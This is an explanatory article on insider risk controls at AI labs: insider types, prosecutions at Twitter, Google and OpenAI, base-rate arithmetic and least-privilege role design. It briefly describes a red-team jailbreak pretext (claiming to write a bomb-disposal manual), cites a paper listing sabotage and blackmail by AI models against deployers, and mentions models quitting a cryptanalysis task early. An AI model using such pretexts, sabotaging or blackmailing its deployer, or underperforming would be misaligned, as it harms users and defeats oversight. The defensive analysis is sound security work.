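# Insider risk controls for AI lab staff who handle sensitive safety data

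## What safety data is and who inside a lab can misuse it

Some staff at AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, read users' conversations with a model to investigate abuse or find out why an answer went wrong. Others try to make a model misbehave so that engineers can fix the fault before release, or measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Safety data means the sensitive records from this work: user conversations, red-team outputs and dangerous-capability findings. Insider risk controls are meant to keep people with access to these records from using them to cause harm.

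Staff need sensitive records to do safety work, so a lab cannot solve the problem by locking the records away. Engineers need to read harmful transcripts to repair the safeguards that let them through, and employees need to see worrying test results to object when managers play them down. Every control therefore hinders safety work as well as costing money, and some of the burden falls on employees who have done nothing wrong.

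### The three kinds of safety data

A user conversation is the text, files and images that a person exchanges with a model, often stored with an account name and a time. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot over several evenings how to leave a violent husband, and mentions her town, her workplace and the day she plans to go. Someone on the team that looks for misuse of the product may need to read the conversation if an automatic filter has flagged it, and an engineer may need to if she reports a bad answer. Almost nobody else needs to read it. If an employee who knows the husband looks her up, she is the one harmed, and the company may never learn of it.

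Red-team outputs come from testers who deliberately attack a model. They look for wording that gets past its guardrails, which Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe as a way to catch seriously harmful responses, such as instructions for a bomb. A record of one session might hold forty failed attempts, then the prompt that worked (perhaps the tester claimed to be writing a bomb disposal manual), then the model's full instructions. The testers need that record, as do the engineers who repair the guardrail and any outside evaluators who check the repair. Misuse mostly hurts the public, though the company's reputation is also at risk. The instructions may be accurate, and even the prompt alone is useful to someone who takes it, because it will keep working against the released model until the fault is fixed.

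Dangerous-capability findings are results that show how a model can help with weapons, cyberattacks or similar harms. For example, in a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

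An earlier, milder case shows roughly how many people can learn of such a finding before it is published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. One researcher worked with the model on HAWK, and a second built the software for the AES attempt. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the AES result. Academics helped confirm the findings, HAWK's designers received the findings on their scheme in June, and government and industry partners saw advance copies before publication in late July. Publication did no damage because no system in use depended on either target. If the attacks had worked against live systems, all of these people would have had information worth stealing.

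Such a secret can be very short. In the AES work, the model's first runs ended with messages saying, in effect, that nothing was left to find. Progress began after a researcher complained that the models were not trying because they assumed the task was impossible. An outsider who learned only that a weakness exists, and roughly where, would likewise start with reason to think the search could succeed. That is one plausible reason the two companies withhold even their dates.

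### Why model weights are a different asset

Most published lab security plans focus on protecting a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, rather than safety data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Weights are comparatively easy to contain because they are large files that only software reads. A lab can keep them on a limited set of machines, restrict how much data leaves those machines, and let staff use the model without access to the files. Safety data is harder to contain because it is useful only if people read it, and anyone who reads it can take it out of the lab by photographing a screen or remembering a sentence.

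A lab that protects its weights well may therefore still leave its safety data exposed. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anybody with access to the code could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI replied that the shared repository does not contain the weights, that much of its most sensitive work is under stricter controls, and that it has since restricted access to sensitive work. The reply leaves open how many people could read a test result on Slack.

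### Insiders and insider risk

An insider is anyone a lab has given access, including contractors and outside evaluators. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm through that access, whether deliberately, carelessly or under pressure.

Some specialists, such as Martin and Mercer, define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Under their definition a lab has few insiders and has to find them, while under the broader one everyone who reads safety data is an insider and the lab has to ask what each of them can access. The broader definition is more useful for designing controls, because controls apply to everyone, and it is closer to official American usage. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies that usage to AI models, but the wording it quotes dates from 2012 and concerns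 people, who may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". That wording's focus on harm to the security of the United States does not carry over to labs, where snooping on a conversation may harm only a single user.

Including contractors matters in practice. Martin and Mercer observe that many technology companies rely on poorly paid gig workers for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and know little about those workers' values. Low pay is not evidence of bad intent, but a lab that carefully screens and trains its salaried staff has controlled only part of its risk if it gives the same transcripts to a contractor's workers, whom it has never met.

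### Five kinds of insider

The curious snooper looks up a former partner, a celebrity or a neighbour. Snoopers usually act on their own initiative and often intend no further harm, but the user they look up still loses privacy.

A careless employee can also expose safety data, for example by pasting a red-team transcript into a channel with two thousand members or leaving a laptop on a train. The damage depends more on how much data the employee had access to than on the mistake itself.

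The thief or spy takes material for money, for a rival or for a state. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside power recruits and directs them. These powers include China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Recruitment tends to be slow. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), says that an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. Some of these insiders act under pressure, and they might report it instead of taking material if the lab gave them a safe way to do so.

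The impostor gets the job under a false identity and is hostile from the first day. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors, in a filing before its November stock-market listing, that such applicants had already targeted the company. Generative AI has made the method easier. According to TechRadar, software can write the application, produce the documents and feed the candidate answers during a live remote interview, so a small group can run many false candidates at once.

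The last type of insider is an employee who discloses data out of concern for safety. This person believes the lab is hiding or neglecting a danger and takes the evidence to a board member, regulator, outside researcher or journalist.

Martin and Mercer compare insiders by intention, outside influence, concealment, timing and access. Access depends on the job. The other four characteristics sort the five kinds roughly like this:

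| Insider | Acts deliberately? | Directed from outside? | Conceals it? | When the intention forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious snooper | Yes | No | Usually | After joining |
| Careless employee | No | No, unless tricked | Rarely | Never |
| Thief or spy | Yes | Often | Yes | Usually after joining |
| Impostor | Yes | Usually | Yes | Before joining |
| Employee who discloses over safety | Yes | No | Sometimes | After seeing something at work |

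The strongest evidence is about when insiders turn. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Known cases exclude infiltrators who were never caught, so they may understate how common infiltration is.

### Why a worried employee is not a spy

An insider who leaks out of conscience and one who spies can look identical in an access log. Both open files their current task does not require, may keep copies, and prefer private channels. Official terms do little to distinguish them. Pistillo and colleagues list Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who gave classified material to the press, in the same note as Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, who spied for Moscow and Havana. They also list whistleblowing with sabotage and blackmail among the acts by which an AI model could harm its deployer. Under the usage they describe,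 an insider's belief that the act was right does not change how it is classified.

An agency that guards state secrets may be able to defend that position, but a lab has good reasons to reject it, including legal ones. Some reports of wrongdoing or danger are protected disclosures, which means the law protects the person who makes them from retaliation. A lab that pursues such a person as a spy may itself be at fault. The law gives no comparable protection to someone who sells test results to a competitor.

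The lab also needs these employees' knowledge. According to the people who spoke to AsiaOne, OpenAI staff had warned senior leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. They said staff complained partly that too many colleagues could see too much. A security team that treated these staff as suspects would have silenced the best available critics of its access controls. Seeing this, other employees would have kept quiet about dangers in the models as well.

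Good motives do not make every disclosure harmless, though. An employee who publishes working instructions for a weapon to prove that the guardrails fail endangers the public, and one who gives a journalist a stranger's conversation harms that stranger. A spy facing dismissal can also claim to have acted on conscience. Investigators do better to establish what left the company and who received it before they argue about motive, which matters a great deal in disputes such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

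### Three controls and when each one acts

According to Constantin, Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. These correspond to background checks, least privilege and monitoring, the three controls that a lab has to weigh against one another.

A background check takes place before a candidate gets access. The lab, or a firm it hires, verifies the candidate's identity and history and, where the law allows, looks for a criminal record. In principle, the check works best against impostors, because their stories are already false when the lab checks them. It is much less effective against someone who becomes a threat two years later, because there was nothing to find at the time of hiring.

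Under least privilege, each person receives only the access their present task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The rule requires no judgement of anybody's character, so it limits snoopers, spies and careless employees alike. It also slows honest staff, who must ask for access and wait, and hinders research that depends on somebody noticing a pattern in material outside their own project.

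Monitoring takes place after access, when software records who opened what and analysts look for behaviour that departs from a person's normal pattern. This method is weaker against impostors because, as TechRadar points out, a candidate who was hostile from the start never produces an innocent baseline for comparison. Monitoring also has the most direct effect on employees who raise concerns, who may reasonably wonder who is reading the log.

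### Whom the labs are recruiting

Labs are staffing this work with people from intelligence and law enforcement. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report of 24 November 2026, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence personnel to monitor its own employees, in posts it calls "internal risk" roles. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The reports followed the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in a conference room, a case that led researchers to call for tighter limits on employee access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*).

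The hiring figures in circulation come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data. According to Ma, who cites Reuters' compilation of the data, Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, while OpenAI went from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Both companies more than doubled their hiring in a year. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes these hires as recruitment to catch moles, which overstates what the figures show. Counterintelligence also includes outward-facing work, such as tracking foreign hacking groups, so the number of new staff who investigate colleagues is probably smaller. The counts also aren't adjusted for the companies' overall growth.

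The job adverts are more informative about what the labs want to protect. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* advert described the team's concern as the company's "IP and trade secrets". The newer advert describes people and data as critical assets. *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence*, a summary of the same post, mentions technical analysis and sensitive interviews. The change matters for users because a private conversation with a chatbot is data but hardly a trade secret of the lab.

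OpenAI has raised its requirements too. By Huxiu's account, the company asked for three years' experience when it advertised for an insider risk investigator in early 2024, and its current advert for a senior investigator lists at least eight years and a US security clearance as requirements. Such a career prepares someone well to find spies and impostors, but less obviously to judge whether a researcher who has spoken to a regulator was within their rights. Much may depend on the personnel and legal staff who, according to the advert, will work with the investigator.

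## How often insiders cause harm, and what past cases show

Nobody outside the labs knows how often their staff misuse safety data, and the labs may not know either. Many incidents probably leave no victim who could complain. Anyone deciding how much control is worthwhile has to reason from a few prosecutions at technology companies, some larger collections of cases from government and industry, and simple arithmetic.

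Court papers from three prosecutions show what access each person had and how the company found out. The Twitter case concerns users' private data, the Google case concerns trade secrets, and the OpenAI case concerns an alleged attempt to record executives. The Google and OpenAI cases are still relevant because labs also use the controls that failed there to protect safety data.

### Twitter: private account details for Saudi officials

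Two Twitter employees looked up users' private details for Saudi officials in 2014 and 2015, according to prosecutors. The details could have helped the officials identify and locate critics of the royal family, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East and North Africa, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who kept the site running. Neither needed users' personal data for his job. *Criminal Complaint*, by an FBI agent (Wu, 2019), reports that both could still see users' email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and IP addresses. An IP address identifies an internet connection and can help to locate the person using it. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to the internal tool that displayed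 this data. This is an example of standing access, a permission that remains whether or not the holder has a current reason to use it.

Abouammo met a Saudi official in June 2014 on an office tour he had helped arrange, and again in London that December, when the official gave him a watch. He later advertised the watch for at least $25,000. Twitter required staff to report gifts worth more than $100. Within a week of the London meeting, he viewed the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi government. Wu traces at least $300,000 in payments from the official, much of it through a relative's bank account in Lebanon. Twitter's systems recorded every lookup, but the company could not see the bank transfers.

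Alzabarah's lookups were far more conspicuous. On 14 May 2015 he flew to Washington and back within a day, after telling his wife that a Saudi royal's office had asked him to come. A week later he began opening private account data again, after almost three months without doing so. By mid-November he had opened the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on a single day in June. He continued the lookups during a month's approved leave in Saudi Arabia. On 6 June he looked up four users within half an hour, and later that day the official saved a note about the same four people. The note included one man's likely age, his phone type and the minute he had last logged in.

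Twitter failed to remove permissions that no current task required. Had it done so, neither man could have opened the accounts. It also failed to act on its logs. A simple rule, such as alerting a manager when an engineer opens a thousand accounts in a day, would have caught Alzabarah in June. The same rule would have missed Abouammo, who opened only a few accounts on a few days. Misuse like his is harder for a lab to spot, because reading one conversation can be enough to ruin somebody. Wu notes that since December 2015 Twitter has limited access to staff whose duties require it.

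The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter late in 2015 that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah. Wu does not explain what alerted the company. When managers confronted Alzabarah on 2 December, he admitted opening the data and claimed he had done it out of curiosity. Without an outside warning, a company might well have believed him and recorded the case as snooping. Twitter put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out. The next morning he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family.

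No jury has tested the allegations against Alzabarah. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent and money laundering, and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists the resentencing hearing for 26 June 2025 but gives no result. The Supreme Court later took up whether prosecutors had tried the count of falsifying a record in the right district, a question that does not bear on what he did with users' data.

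### Google: Linwei Ding and the files in his personal account

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the data centres that train its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of this information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. Tighter access rules might have reduced what he could take but could not have kept him from files his job required.

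Google had several chances to notice the theft. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from company files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In early December 2023, Google detected a different upload, to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Within about a week he had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned.

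Three days after that, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, citing the indictment, reports that security staff then checked the cameras at his office and found that a colleague had scanned his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was in China. They discovered the uploads, some of them more than a year and a half old, only when they searched his network history.

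Monitoring therefore produced one useful alert, but the investigation that followed was too narrow. A search in early December of Ding's past activity would probably have exposed him before he left. Contractual promises did little good. Google's staff had agreed to protect its secrets and had been trained to do so, and Twitter's employees had signed confidentiality agreements.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand, though he is appealing. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)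 reports a sentence of one year minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Lists of espionage cases that included Ding after the verdict should now classify his case as trade secret theft.

### OpenAI: the recorder in the conference room

The OpenAI case is still an allegation, and the law presumes the defendant innocent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade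 secrets.

Alfozan had no authority to use the room or join its meetings, but office cameras showed him nearby on several dates. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI also alleges that he left a bag containing a second recorder in another room.

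The other alleged warning signs would have been hard to act on. Prosecutors say Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, as any engineer booking a meeting might. The FBI also alleges that he worked out how to plant the device using his wife's chatbot account, where his employer could not have seen the questions (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

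If the allegation is right, physical security failed, since he entered a room that was closed to him and no camera covered it. Staff found the recorder, and OpenAI then used its own models to help trace where it had come from. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, but prosecutors say meetings in the room often covered technical progress and capabilities. A lab could restrict a dangerous-capability finding to ten people and still have it leak if they discuss it in a room that nobody has checked for recording devices.

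The evidence of a foreign connection is in dispute. Prosecutors alleged that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a Saudi royal who wanted him to come home and work on an AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). A job offer from home is weak evidence on its own, because many foreign engineers probably receive one. In November the judge who had ordered his detention agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a foreign agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. In early December they asked for his return to custody, while his lawyer said he had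 complied with every condition, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

The Twitter and OpenAI cases together do not justify suspecting Saudi staff. Abouammo was an American citizen, and the allegations against Alfozan remain unproven. Foreign officials recruited at Twitter by building relationships with people who had useful access, so it is better for a lab to ask which of its staff have such access than where they were born.

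### What the larger collections add

Three cases are too few to show which features are typical, but Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, a computer security group, has collected insider cases since 2001. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, 2012) draws on more than 700 of them. The researchers used court records and press reports, and in some cases interviewed investigators, victims or offenders. They found that sabotage, theft of intellectual property and fraud follow different patterns. Saboteurs tend to be technical staff with a grievance. People who steal intellectual property often take material they worked on, and many do so within about a month of leaving.

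Ding only partly fits that description. He downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before he resigned, but he had started collecting them about nineteen months earlier. A lab that examined only the final month of a departing researcher's activity would have seen only the end of such a theft.

An earlier CERT study, by Keeney and colleagues with the US Secret Service in 2005, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage. A bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager, had triggered more than nine in ten of the attacks. About four in five of the attackers had behaved oddly at work beforehand, for instance by arguing with colleagues or missing shifts. These findings are useful for deciding when to end a dismissed engineer's access, but less useful for finding a snooper or a paid informant, who may be content at work. Less than a month before Twitter confronted him, Alzabarah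 wrote in a private note that he was delighted with his promotion.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 Americans who spied, using public sources such as court records, news reports and books. It was produced by PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. Most of the spies had volunteered rather than waiting for a foreign agency to find them, so training lab staff to recognise suspicious strangers at conferences addresses only part of the risk. But these spies mostly worked in or around government and had state secrets to sell to well-known buyers. The proportion of volunteers may be different at a company whose engineers receive job offers from abroad every month.

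Shaw and Sellers arranged findings like these into a sequence in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). A person begins with a predisposition, such as poor social skills or a history of breaking rules. Stress follows, perhaps from debt, divorce or a missed promotion, and then behaviour that worries colleagues. The employer responds badly, by ignoring the behaviour or by reacting so harshly that the person's grievance deepens. The risk of a hostile act rises as these factors accumulate, though most people who have some of them never harm anyone.

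The employer's own conduct is the most useful part of the model for a lab, because the lab controls it. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder, and that some who had warned about lax controls came to believe managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan study settings where a single insider can do enormous damage. Their cases come from nuclear sites, armies, laboratories and bodyguards, and include the two guards who killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. Every known theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are understood involved an insider or an insider's help. Above all, Bunn and Sagan warn organisations against believing that insider threats exist only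 elsewhere. They also advise against relying on any one protection, including background checks, and against assuming that somebody will act on a warning sign just because several colleagues saw it. Google's handling of Ding in December 2023 fits the last point well. Because Bunn and Sagan chose their cases to illustrate failures, the guide cannot show how often the same practices work.

### Why the collections cannot give a rate

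All of these collections cover only insiders who were caught. A case usually enters a public file only after the organisation notices the harm, traces it to a person and reports it, and the report becomes public. Cases drop out at every stage. Snooping is probably the most undercounted kind of insider harm, because a company that finds an employee reading a former partner's messages can dismiss the employee without a trial or a press release.

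The cases that surface may also be unrepresentative. The judge in Ding's case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding spoke publicly as the head of a rival company while still on Google's payroll. A more careful thief would have left fewer traces, so researchers studying public files would have had less chance to learn their methods.

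The files also contain almost no innocent people. They show that four in five saboteurs behaved oddly beforehand, but not how many harmless employees argue with colleagues or miss shifts. A lab needs to know how common such behaviour is among ordinary staff to judge it as a warning sign. If one harmless employee in ten behaves this way, far more harmless people than saboteurs will do so.

Selection can also make insiders look too common. Twitter averaged roughly 3,500 staff across 2014 and 2015, or about 7,000 employee-years (one employee-year is one person employed for one year). It had two insiders in that time, about one for every 3,500 employee-years. Applying that rate to an AI lab would be wrong, because the case is famous only for the insiders Twitter had. The rate leaves out the hundreds of technology companies of similar size that had no known case in those years.

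### What a clean record proves

Even a lab with no known incidents can put an upper limit on its base rate, the share of staff who would misuse access in a given period. Suppose it has accumulated 5,000 employee-years. If incidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per employee-year, the chance of seeing none is about *e* to the power of −5,000*r*, which falls to 5% when 5,000*r* is about 3. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 incidents per 5,000 employee-years. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

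The result is an upper bound on the incident rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be far lower, but a lab of 5,000 people that averages up to about three incidents a year could also have a year with none by luck. A year without incidents therefore doesn't show that there is no risk.

The calculation also assumes the lab would have noticed every incident. If it would have noticed only half, the ceiling doubles to 6 in 5,000, and if only one in ten, it rises to 30 in 5,000. A lab that doesn't log who opens user conversations has almost no chance of noticing a snooper, so its clean record is very weak evidence that no one snooped. It may be better evidence that there were no large thefts of files, if the lab watches closely for those. It therefore makes sense to calculate a separate ceiling for each kind of harm.

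Slow detection makes a clean record even weaker evidence. Google took about nineteen months to discover Ding's first uploads, and Twitter took nearly a year after Abouammo's first lookup to confront anyone. A lab that has employed 2,500 people for two years has 5,000 employee-years, but if incidents take a year to surface, only those from the first 2,500 would have been discovered. The ceiling on the incident rate is then 3 in 2,500 employee-years. This problem is worse for fast-growing AI labs, because many of their employee-years are recent.

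Labs could tighten the limit by pooling their records. Ten labs with 5,000 employee-years each and no incidents could set the limit at 3 in 50,000. They would have to count incidents the same way and report them honestly, including the embarrassing ones. The pooled figure would be better evidence than any lab has alone, but it would hide differences between labs. It would also mislead if a foreign agency began recruiting at several labs at once, because incidents would then no longer be independent.

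### Why most people a test flags are innocent

When very few staff are guilty, even an accurate screening method can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Imagine a lab with 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are misusing their access. A method that flags 80% of guilty people and only 5% of innocent ones would be impressive for any real prediction of human behaviour, but it would flag about 250 innocent staff along with 4 of the 5 guilty ones.

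| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Innocent | about 250 | about 4,745 | 4,995 |
| Total | about 254 | about 4,746 | 5,000 |

Of the 254 people the method flags, 4 are guilty, or about 1.6%. The other 250 are innocent. Because innocent staff outnumber guilty ones by 999 to 1, even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The method also misses one guilty person.

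By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged people who are guilty is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of staff who are guilty, *s* is the share of guilty people the method flags, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. If the original example had 3 guilty people instead of 5, the share of flagged people who are guilty would fall below 1%. To raise that share to half with 5 guilty people, the lab would need to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.08%, wrongly flagging only 4 of the 4,995 innocent staff.

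The flag is still useful. It raises the chance that an employee is guilty from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 64, a roughly sixteenfold increase. That is enough to justify a quick, discreet review, but far from enough to justify suspending someone. The same reasoning counts against mass polygraph screening, and it applies each time monitoring software scans the whole staff.

A lab can improve the odds that a flagged person is guilty by adding a second test. If the 254 flagged people took a test with the same accuracy but unrelated errors, about 3 guilty people and 12 or 13 innocent ones would remain on average, so roughly one suspect in five would be guilty. A third such test would raise the share to about four in five, but the three tests together would miss nearly half of the guilty people. In practice, the errors are usually related. A researcher who works odd hours because of a new baby may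 trigger alerts for both late logins and unusual downloads, and the two alerts together are then not much stronger evidence than one.

Who is among the 250 depends on what the method looks for. A method that searches access logs for signs of spying will also flag worried employees, who can leave the same traces. At 1.6%, an investigator who treats a flag as evidence of guilt will nearly always accuse an innocent employee.

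Evidence that points to a specific act is much stronger than a general profile. Few innocent engineers open 5,500 private accounts in a day or ask a colleague to scan their badge while they are in China. Such signs therefore have a very low false positive rate, and a lab can reasonably investigate them at once.

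## Deciding who gets access and when it ends

A lab can limit access without knowing which employees would misuse it. Suppose again that 5 of 5,000 employees would misuse private conversations. If only 30 people can open the conversations, and those 30 are typical of the staff, there is about a 97% chance that none of the 5 is among them. If 400 people can open them, the chance falls to about 66%.

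The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the rule of least privilege in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Under this rule, people and the software acting for them get only the access their assigned tasks require. A lab that follows it has to work out what data it holds and which tasks need that data before deciding which people get access.

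### From data stores to roles

The first job is to list every place where safety data is stored. A single red-team transcript may exist in the testing tool, a spreadsheet of results, a slide for managers, a chat thread, the training set engineers built to fix the fault, and a contractor's laptop. Restricting access to the testing tool achieves little if anyone can open the spreadsheet. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the think tank RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point about training methods. A method can exist as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

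AI assistants belong on the list as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to an employee without permission to see it. The simplest remedy is to limit the assistant to the permissions of whoever is asking. Labs have not settled how to manage software that acts more independently. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts what the field most needed, and permission rules for AI agents ranked third in importance.

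Next, the lab rates each store by the harm its worst record could cause. Most red-team transcripts pose little risk, but a store that holds even one set of working weapon instructions must be protected as strictly as those instructions, unless the lab moves them elsewhere. Ratings can also go out of date. A prompt that defeats a guardrail loses much of its value once engineers fix the fault, while a woman's conversation about her violent husband can still hurt her years later.

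The lab then lists the tasks that require access to each data store, specifically enough that somebody could refuse a request. "Check whether last week's repair stops the bomb-disposal prompt" justifies opening one transcript and its variants for a few days, whereas "safety research" would justify opening anything. Many tasks need less than the full record. For example, a manager deciding whether to release a model may need to know how often an attack succeeds, but can usually decide without reading the instructions it produced.

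The lab groups tasks into roles and attaches permissions to the roles. NIST also recommends separating duties so that the staff who administer permissions do not also administer the logs of how people use them. Otherwise one person could open a data store and delete the record of having done so.

### Five roles and three kinds of data

The table below is a reasonable starting point for a large lab. A small lab, where the same person attacks and repairs the model, would have to merge some rows.

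| Role | User conversations | Red-team outputs | Dangerous-capability findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse investigator | Yes, for an open case, because the evidence is in the conversation | Only attacks that resemble the case, to recognise a known method | Summary, to know which subjects are urgent |
| Red-teamer | No, because testers write their own prompts | Yes, for the current project, to build on earlier attempts | Only for the hazard under test, to judge whether an answer is dangerous |
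| Model trainer | Samples without names or account details, because training needs examples and not identities | Yes, for the fault under repair, because the repair depends on the exact wording | No, unless the repair depends on the finding |
| Support agent | The one conversation a user has complained about, to answer the complaint | No, because no support task uses them | No, for the same reason |
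| Executive | No, because counts and summaries are enough for decisions | Summary, with examples on request, to judge how serious a fault is | Yes, for a pending decision, because nobody can weigh a danger they have not seen |

Executives are likely to object to the limits in their row. Seniority tends to bring broad access by default, but senior staff often have less use for raw records than the people who work for them, and their accounts would be especially valuable to a spy. The last cell is an exception because if executives saw only summaries of dangerous findings, whoever wrote the summaries could play the danger down.

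The model trainer's access to conversations is harder to settle. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has mentioned her town, her employer and the day she plans to leave. The lab may have to either keep such conversations out of training samples or treat the trainer as someone who reads private conversations.

### Access that expires

A person's role should make them eligible for temporary access, not give them permanent access. Under time-limited access, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "just-in-time" access, an investigator requests a particular set of conversations and gives a case number. The system checks that the investigator's role allows the request and grants access for, say, five days. Access then ends automatically, and an investigator who needs longer has to ask again.

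Alzabarah's old permission at Twitter still worked after almost three months without use. If it had expired, he would have had to invent a reason for needing access and put it in writing. A false reason may well succeed, but an investigator can later compare it with what the person opened.

For the most harmful data, a second person should approve each request. NIST calls this dual authorisation and suggests rotating the approvers, since two people who always work together could collude. The approver must understand the work well enough to notice an odd request and should not report to the person making it. NIST also cautions against dual authorisation where safety depends on an immediate response. If a user appears to be planning an imminent attack, an investigator should be able to open the conversation at once and explain the decision to a reviewer the next day.

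Some staff will still need standing access, such as the engineers who keep the storage running. The lab should review their access, perhaps every three months for the stores with the most harmful data and every year for the rest. The reviewer needs to see when each person last used the permission. A permission should lapse unless someone makes a case for keeping it, because the review will change very little if permissions renew by default.

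### Counting exposure

A lab can measure its progress in reducing access by counting person-days, the number of people with access multiplied by the number of days each has it. If 400 people have standing access to a store all year, the exposure is 400 × 365 = 146,000 person-days. If 30 people have access for 40 days each, the exposure is 1,200 person-days, a reduction of more than 99%, and about three people can open the store on an average day.

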